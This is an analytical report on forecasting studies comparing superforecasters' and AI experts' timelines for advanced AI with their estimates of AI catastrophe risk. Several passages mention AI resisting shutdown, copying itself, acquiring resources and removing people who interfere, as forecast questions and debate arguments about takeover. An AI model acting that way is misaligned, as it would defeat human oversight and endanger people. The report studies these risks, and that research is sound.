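| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

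Far fewer people answered the date question than the risk questions. At most 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave a date, compared with 88 and 29 who answered the extinction question. The median date across experts of all kinds, based on 24 answers, was also 2046.

As a group, the experts gave earlier dates and higher risks than the superforecasters, which fits the expected link between short timelines and pessimism. Who the experts were may explain part of this difference. According to the tournament report, 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. As with the regional differences in the AI Impacts survey, the two groups can differ in this way even if dates and risk are unrelated within each group.

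The fixed cut-offs give a different result. For a 2022 survey, a date is early if it falls by 2042, so both groups' median dates are late. Both extinction medians are below 10%, which puts the typical member of each group on the diagonal, late and relaxed. If risk means catastrophe instead of extinction, the AI experts' medians of 2046 and 12% make the typical AI expert a long-timeline pessimist. That label is fragile because the medians exceed the cut-offs by only four years and two percentage points, and because the median date comes from nine people and the median risk from thirty.

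The teams' written arguments help explain how someone could expect advanced AI soon and still think it unlikely to cause extinction. Hadshar found two main points of dispute: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have any plausible way of killing nearly everyone. Sceptics on the second point argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and could use means such as engineered pathogens or attacks on supply chains. None of these sceptical arguments depends on AGI being far off. One team recorded that a few of its members had median dates within a decade, and any of them who accepted the argument about remote populations would be a short-timeline optimist.

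### How much of the gap dates could explain

The experts' extinction estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' (3% versus 0.38%). No published analysis measures how much of that gap is due to differing timelines, but the medians allow a rough calculation.

One way to separate out the effect of timelines is to treat risk by a date as the chance that AGI arrives by then times the risk if it does, as at the start of the report. Participants forecast the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Dividing the gap in risk by the gap in the chance of AGI gives the part of the gap in risk that timelines don't explain. The last three columns are calculated from the published medians.

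| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in risk | Gap in chance of AGI | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200-fold | 9-fold | 22-fold |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37-fold | 2.2-fold | 16-fold |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9-fold | 1.2-fold | 6.8-fold |

Disagreement about dates matters more for near horizons, as the formula implies. The superforecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 and the AI experts gave it 87%, a difference too small to matter much. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the "left over" column is just a rough guide to size.

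The institute's postmortem survey, sent to participants between November 2022 and February 2023, allows a second calculation with more people. It covered 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, who received no rewards and had no team discussion. They estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 and the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. Here AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

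| Postmortem respondents | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The unconditional figures are these same people's forecasts from the tournament, which is why they differ slightly from the medians for everyone.

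These answers allow us to change one estimate while holding the others fixed. For superforecasters, worlds with AGI by 2070 contribute 13% × 1% = 0.13 percentage points of the 0.225% total. The remaining 0.095 points come from the other 87% of worlds, implying a risk of about 0.11% in those worlds. If superforecasters kept both risk estimates but adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI, their total would be 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%.

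The reverse swap has a much larger effect. The same steps for the experts imply a risk of about 1% if AGI does not arrive by 2070. If superforecasters kept their own 13% probability of AGI by 2070 but adopted the experts' two risk figures, their overall estimate would be 0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1%, or about 1.65%, most of the way to the experts' 2%.

The result also holds for transformative AI, which the institute defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 15%. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 15%, their total risk estimate would rise only to about 0.32%, because they put the risk at just 1% even if the growth happens.

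Both calculations treat the medians of separate questions as one person's views, which they may not be. They also leave out the possibility that someone who pictures AGI in 2046 thinks it more dangerous than someone who pictures it in 2060, because there would be less time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* models the risk as 26% if AGI arrives in 2046 and 12% if it arrives in 2060, so the earlier date is about twice as risky. Multiplying that by the 1.2-fold effect of whether AGI arrives before 2100 gives a factor of about 2.5, leaving a threefold gap. Dates therefore plausibly explain a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 in an eightfold difference, and most of the rest has to be disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

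### Timelines within one person's view

When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. It also rose to 1% when they assumed transformative AI. The experts' median tripled under the AGI assumption. In their own reasoning, respondents therefore roughly followed the expected pattern of associating earlier AI with more danger.

That rise has a limit. If all of a person's AI risk came from worlds with AGI by 2070, and they gave those worlds a 13% chance, then assuming AGI by 2070 would multiply their risk estimate by 1 ÷ 0.13, or 7.7. The superforecasters' estimate rose by a factor of 4.4, which implies that, on the median figures, a little under 60% of their risk comes from those worlds. The experts' share is 60%. Although the two groups differ greatly in how worried they are, their worry depends on early AGI to a similar degree.

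The conditional answers do not isolate the effect of early arrival. Assuming AGI by 2070 removes the chance that it never arrives and leaves it at least thirty years to do harm before 2100. Someone who thought AGI equally dangerous in any decade would still give a higher answer under that assumption. Separating the effects would require asking the same person about arrival in, for example, 2035 and 2065, and counting harm over the same number of years after each.

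When the horizon extends from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' median rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from sixfold to just over twofold. Based on these medians, superforecasters place about two thirds of the danger from AGI after 2100, while experts place nearly all of it before then. Some of the superforecasters' apparent optimism is an expectation that any disaster would be slow, which forecasts that stop at 2100 don't include.

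Even so, the median superforecaster would stay well under the 10% line after becoming certain of AGI by 2070, whichever horizon the question used. If they came to expect AGI early enough, they would become a short-timeline optimist but not a pessimist.

### The spread among individuals

Forecasts varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. The institute released participants' forecasts, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analysed the 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100, expressing them as yearly risks. Converted to total risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the median is about 1%, the 5th percentile about one in a million, the 95th about 37%, and the highest about 92%. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters.

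The 95th percentile is therefore about 400,000 times the 5th. Among people who expect AGI this century, disagreement about when it will arrive cannot explain a range that wide, because it can make one person's answer at most twice another's. Timing could matter more among people who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100. Someone who gives it a 1% chance and someone who is certain of it could differ a hundredfold while agreeing on its dangers, but that is still a small part of the range.

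Some of the spread may be noise. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the study, said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A person who writes 0.0001% and one who writes 0.01% may be about equally sure that extinction will not happen. This hardly affects a count of optimists, because both forecasts are far below 10%, but it would affect a correlation.

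No published analysis appears to report the correlation between participants' AGI dates and their extinction estimates, or to count how many participants paired an early date with a low estimate or a late date with a high one. A small analysis is possible, since at most 58 people (34 superforecasters and 24 experts) gave a date for advanced AI and nearly everyone in the tournament gave an extinction estimate. With 58 pairs, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.26 either way, so the analysis could detect a strong link but could not tell a weak one from none. The postmortem survey could supply up to 137 pairs, with a margin of about 0.17, if each person's estimated chance of AGI by 2070 replaced the date. As with AI Impacts' data, it would be best to rank the answers first, since taking logarithms would fail on the seven zeros.

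A separate exercise also has paired answers. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the superforecasting tournaments, asked superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. They also forecast when AGI would arrive and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes a public spreadsheet of their probabilities. Because all the respondents are superforecasters, the data could show whether dates and risk are linked within that group, without the mixing of groups that complicates the tournament.

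### Which forecasts came true

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. Three of the four resolved AI questions concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

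| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, which supports the experts' earlier dates but is much weaker evidence for their risk estimates. If these results made the superforecasters certain of AGI by 2070, their conditional answers would put the risk at about 1% by 2100, a third of the 3% that the experts gave unconditionally.

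Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the accuracy results don't support either higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. But the accuracy score pools every subject, so it cannot show whether the participants who were right about AI progress were more or less worried about AI.

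In an earlier analysis, Hadshar compared the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores against everyone else, and the high scorers gave lower extinction risks (0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts). This seemed to favour the optimists, because it would be a reason to trust low estimates if people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, which Hadshar suggests could be because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. The top fifth of experts also contained only five people.

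### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to survey the same people repeatedly until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Few are likely to specialize in existential risk, so LEAP's sample is closer to AI Impacts' than to the tournament's.

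The early surveys included capability forecasts, on which the experts varied widely, but did not cover catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

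The panel forecast both AGI dates and catastrophe risks in consecutive surveys in the spring of 2026. For the dates, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters give the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

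Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are not medians in the sense used for other surveys. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century reaches an overall probability of 50% only when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts pass 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so 62.5% falls at about 2057, a figure calculated from group medians. Both 2050 and 2057 are later than 2046, the fixed cut-off for 2026, so the typical expert counts as late.

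Weeks later, the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the tournament defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

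| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Like the tournament's conditional forecasts, these answers suggest that the typical respondent thinks faster AI is more dangerous. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists gave Kokotajlo's reason, that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would escalate to killing a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

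The rapid scenario also holds the date fixed, since every expert imagines the same early arrival. A median of exactly 10% means that up to half of the experts gave a lower figure, and they would be short-timeline optimists if they came to believe in rapid progress. Even in that scenario, the LEAP median is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular speed of progress. This suggests that a panel's risk estimates depend more on who is on it than on the arrival date.

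LEAP therefore asks the same people for dates and catastrophe risk, but neither post reports a correlation between the two. The institute could calculate one, as it has already calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each respondent attributes to AI (for the median expert, about 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress). The sample is probably large enough, since 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys, and a similar overlap between the date and risk surveys would give the correlation a margin of error of about 0.12.

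Comparing the three groups gives weak, mixed evidence. The panel forecast when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They also rated AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years and estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

| Group | Eight-hour tasks, median year | Expect a positive effect | Chance of major harm event |
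|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 58% | 62% |
| Public | 2037 | 42% | 35% |

The groups that expect faster progress are more hopeful about AI overall but also more likely to expect a serious accident. Superforecasters look like short-timeline optimists if one column is used as the risk estimate, and fit the expected diagonal if the other is used. Neither column measures the chance of a catastrophe, and a harm event of this size could happen many times without threatening humanity.

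### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's most quoted early finding was about the speed of progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Readers of the launch post pointed out that the panelists had instead forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

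Two people can forecast the same share of votes for rapid progress even if one thinks it four times as likely as the other does. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it does not. Their forecast share is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%. Another person gives it a 5% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it does not. Their forecast share is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20%, also about 24%.

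Respondents may also have misread the question and given their own probabilities, as at least one panelist admitted doing. In that case the original report would be closer to what they meant, but nobody can tell how many misread the question.

The institute accepted the point and changed its wording. The launch post now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design by arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's verdict in 2030, but not a personal opinion about whether progress was "rapid". It also argued that the panel's collective judgement is worth forecasting in its own right, and that the question was one of many behind the report's conclusions.

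Critics also complained that the survey had no option for people who expected less progress than the slow scenario, and the rewording did not settle this. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The label "slow" may also have led others to treat the scenario as the minimum. The institute replied that panelists were choosing the best match from three options, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

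The scenario question is nearly useless for counting short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists, because it cannot sort people into early and late. The risk forecasts are unaffected, since respondents assumed a scenario and did not have to predict a vote. The 2026 question about AGI has a milder version of the problem. Panelists gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year when that would happen. This is a proper probability, but of agreement rather than of AGI's arrival. Someone who expects AGI in 2043 and thinks their colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2048, which moves them from the early side of the fixed line to the late side.

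## A structured debate between people concerned and sceptical about AI risk

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring superforecasters and experts closer together, some readers suggested that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sceptics were about as confident as the concerned participants that powerful AI would arrive this century.

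### How the debate worked

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

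Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two summarised each other's views. By the end, each side could state the other's main arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining disagreement.

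The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
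| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups was still about 20 percentage points at the end of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to increased government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Under the fixed cut-offs, all 11 sceptics had low risk estimates at the end, and so did two of the concerned participants, at 9% and 2.4%. Many sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that they considered a 1% risk high.

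### The search for a crux

In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and the institute proposed about 250 candidates, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.

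Participants forecast whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer to this question would do the most to bring the two sides together.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the 121 possible pairings, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reached that conclusion, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the institute's averaging method combines into about 22%. The expected gap is then

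0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The expected gap between the two groups is about one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5%, or 1.2 points. Most of the expected narrowing comes from cases where METR finds nothing and the concerned group lowers its risk estimate slightly.

No event on the list would have made the median sceptic a pessimist. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, it would rise to 1.3%. Ordinary progress had even less effect, with the median sceptic putting the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. AI has since solved such problems, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A sceptic who responds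 to these results by expecting AGI sooner, without changing their risk estimate, moves towards short-timeline optimism.

### When the sceptics expect powerful AI

Participants forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", which outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

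Dividing each side's risk estimate by its estimated chance that such AI arrives this century gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The ratio is about 170 to 1, almost the same as before the division, so the sceptics' low risk estimates do not come from doubting that such AI is possible this century.

The sceptics' 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 does not show that they are short-timeline optimists, because their median year could be 2040 or 2090. The institute's published results do not include a median year for powerful AI. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, 90% by 2100 would imply a median of about 2046, just outside the 20-year cutoff for a 2023 survey. But that assumption fails for the concerned side. It would put their median for powerful AI at 2048, three years after their median of 2045 for a more demanding milestone,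 AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future.

The sceptics' median year for that displacement was 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never". They gave several reasons why it might come long after powerful AI. Some important tasks might still need people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. AI's physical skills might lag behind its mental ones, and companies or governments might decide not to deploy it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

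These displacement dates are hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that served them faithfully, or people gradually turning themselves into machines. Someone could expect either outcome soon and welcome it.

Forecasts of economic growth allow a firmer count. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The sceptics' answers ran from 0.1% to 11.2%, and the concerned participants' from 15% to 75%. All 11 sceptics gave it less than a 50% chance, so their median years for this milestone fall after 2070. If timelines are measured by this milestone, every sceptic has the expected combination of a long timeline and a low estimate of risk.

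The concerned participants' median chance of reaching the same milestone by 2070 was 43%, so at least six of the 11 also had median years after 2070. Nine of the 11 finished with risk estimates of 10% or more, so at least four (6 + 9 − 11) were long-timeline pessimists by this measure. This minimum is calculated from the published figures, and it depends on a demanding milestone, because someone can expect AGI decades before growth of 15%, or expect it to cause a catastrophe first.

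Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower risk and four no change. Some took it as evidence that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as a warning that dangerous AI was close. Among the concerned participants, six expected a lower risk and five a higher one.

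### The thousand-year question

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over a much longer period. The harms were AI causing human extinction, halving the human population, or reducing the typical person's well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

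| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, which is why the sceptics' three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%. If each side's medians are treated as one person's views, about a fifth of the harm the sceptic expects falls before 2100, compared with nine tenths for the concerned participant. A question that stops at 2100 therefore leaves out most of the harm that sceptics expect.

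The thousand-year question covered a wider set of harms as well as a longer period, and the wider set of harms raised the sceptics' estimates more. Their median estimate for 2100 was 0.12% for existential catastrophe and 7.6% for the wider set, which is 63 times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years then multiplied the estimate by about four. More than half of the 7.6% comes from people deliberately using AI to make life miserable, for example by building a global surveillance state, to which the median sceptic gave a 4% chance.

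The median sceptic still exceeds 10% only over the longer horizon. The estimates for the first two periods add up to 19.6% by 2200. If the risk between 2100 and 2200 is spread evenly, the total passes 10% in about 2120, so extending a survey's deadline by only twenty years would change how it classifies this person. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at only 3% by 2200, but they were forecasting extinction alone.

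A person's group then depends on their answers about both the date and the risk. The table shows the median sceptic's answers, with an invented early date for powerful AI in the second row.

| Date used | Existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% | Severe harm within 1,000 years: 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces humans in 2450 | On the expected diagonal | Long-timeline pessimist |
| Powerful AI arrives by 2043 (invented) | Short-timeline optimist | On the expected diagonal |

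Counts of long-timeline pessimists based on forecasts for 2100 are therefore probably too low, because they miss people like those in the first row.

A very long horizon creates the opposite problem, because small risks add up. A constant risk of 3.5% per century reaches 30% over a thousand years, yet many people would call someone who expected a 3.5% risk per century an optimist. The 10% cut-off is reasonable for the risk over one lifetime, but over a thousand years it would classify almost anyone who thinks AI carries a continuing risk as a pessimist.

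### Reasons that do not concern dates

Participants also disagreed about what goals a capable AI would have. The sceptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would require killing everyone, that deception and violence have drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. The concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and removing people who might interfere, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Views also varied within each side. One sceptic gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that some other sceptics would find that high.

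As in the tournament, the two sides also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. To see how much this mattered, the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would not require killing everyone. The sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned participants' to 32%. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore explains part of the gap, but the concerned participants' median was still 32 times the sceptics'.

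The two sides also assumed different default outcomes. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If five steps each have a 70% chance, multiplying them gives 17%. The risk of extinction is then 17% if these steps lead to it and 83% if they lead to survival. People who agree on every number can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what happens when a step fails.

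Finally, the two groups trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as part of a broader difference in worldview, in which the concerned side gives more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading.

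### A sample chosen by risk estimate

The institute chose participants because their risk estimates were very low or likely to be high, and it deliberately split them evenly between sceptics and concerned people. People with middling estimates are mostly missing. Because of this selection, the study cannot show how common short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists are. It also cannot give a reliable correlation between timelines and risk for researchers in general, because selecting people from the two ends of one scale tends to make its correlation with another look stronger than it is in the full population. Even without that problem, the margin of error on a correlation from 22 people would be about 0.43 either way.

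## Interviews with 97 researchers and a 2025 survey of 111 experts

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had several reasons for low risk estimates that did not depend on timelines, but there were only 11 of them, and the institute had picked them for their scepticism. Two other studies give some idea of how common such reasons are among AI researchers. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Both studies recorded whether people agreed with arguments for AI risk but, unlike AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, did not collect probabilities of catastrophe.

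### Agreement as a stand-in for a risk estimate

Agreeing with an argument for AI risk is only a proxy for a risk estimate, because most such arguments cover one step on the way to a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher is certain that advanced AI systems will pursue goals slightly different from the ones their designers intended, but thinks that people will catch the problem 95% of the time and that one in twenty of the missed cases would end in catastrophe. The researcher's risk estimate is then 5% × 5% = 0.25%, which is below the 10% line and makes them an optimist even though they fully accept the argument.

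Someone can also reject the arguments about AI's goals and still be very worried about AI. In the interviews, 17 people said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals. Any of them who rejected those arguments would look unconcerned, even if they thought misuse had a 30% chance of killing everyone.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts measured how compelling people found arguments for AI risk separately from how much each argument changed their probability of catastrophe. Every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3, so the ratings barely differed, but the arguments that AI Impacts considered weakest tended to change probabilities least.

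Asking people what worries them most does not give a risk estimate either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that they are not concerned about an existential threat. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation could still think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

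### What the interviewees said

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 people at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Two thirds worked in academia, and 38 were PhD students. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place before ChatGPT came out.

Gates described very general AI systems, which the project loosely called AGI, that could perhaps replace people in every current job, and asked whether they would ever exist and, if so, when. At some point, 73 people said that AGI would come and 30 said that it would not. Nine people said both and are counted in both totals. The analysts then gave each person a single time horizon. They put anyone who had ever given a very wide range in a separate group and used the soonest date mentioned by everyone else.

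| Time until AGI | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Under 50 years | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| Over 200 years | 9 |
| Wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No answer | 4 |

These bands are too broad for the fixed 20-year cut-off. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 is in the same band as someone who expected it in 2070, so the earliest possible cut-off is 50 years.

Gates then put two arguments to the interviewees. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point 55 people called it valid, 40 never did and two gave no answer. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, which is the idea of instrumental convergence from the debate. Again 55 people called the argument valid, while 36 did not and six gave no answer.

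Most of the reasons people gave for rejecting the alignment argument are compatible with expecting AGI within a decade. Some thought that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that companies would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Others said that designers would not give an AI an objective that causes trouble, that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, or that people have alignment problems too. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that designers would avoid creating an incentive to resist shutdown and that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI.

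### Expecting AGI and accepting the argument

The analysts found that people who accepted either argument nearly always expected AGI to arrive, but many who expected AGI rejected the arguments.

The analysts coded whether each person expected AGI at all and whether they accepted the alignment argument as 0 or 1. The published correlation between the two answers was 0.282 among the 92 people who had both. Only one set of whole numbers fits that correlation and the published totals. The counts below are calculated in this way and do not come from a table the analysts published.

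| | Accepted the alignment argument | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Said AGI would come | 46 | 26 |
| Said only that it would not | 6 | 14 |

For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(46 × 14 − 26 × 6) ÷ √(72 × 20 × 52 × 40) = 488 ÷ 1,731 = 0.282

The same method gives similar results for the shutdown argument. Forty-nine of the 72 people who expected AGI accepted the argument, as did six of the 17 who did not expect AGI.

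Of the 52 people who accepted the alignment argument, 46 (88%) expected AGI, but of the 72 who expected AGI, only 46 (64%) accepted the argument. Much of this difference arises because more people expected AGI than accepted the argument. Among all 92, 78% expected AGI and 57% accepted the argument. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 78% of those who accepted the argument would have expected AGI, and about 57% of those who expected AGI would have accepted the argument. The observed shares are only about ten and seven points higher.

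The 26 people who expected AGI but did not accept the argument are the most useful group here, because doubts about whether AGI will arrive cannot explain their answers. They are more than a third of everyone who expected AGI. The six people who accepted the argument but thought AGI would never come show why accepting it is a weak stand-in for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They agreed that such systems would be dangerous, but would presumably have put the probability of catastrophe from AGI by 2100 close to zero.

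### Acceptance by time horizon

People who expected AGI within 50 years accepted the alignment argument more often than those who said 50 to 200 years, as expected, but so did those who said over 200 years. The 50-to-200-year group tended to agree most with the shutdown argument. The analysts were reluctant to conclude much from either pattern because answers varied so widely within each group.

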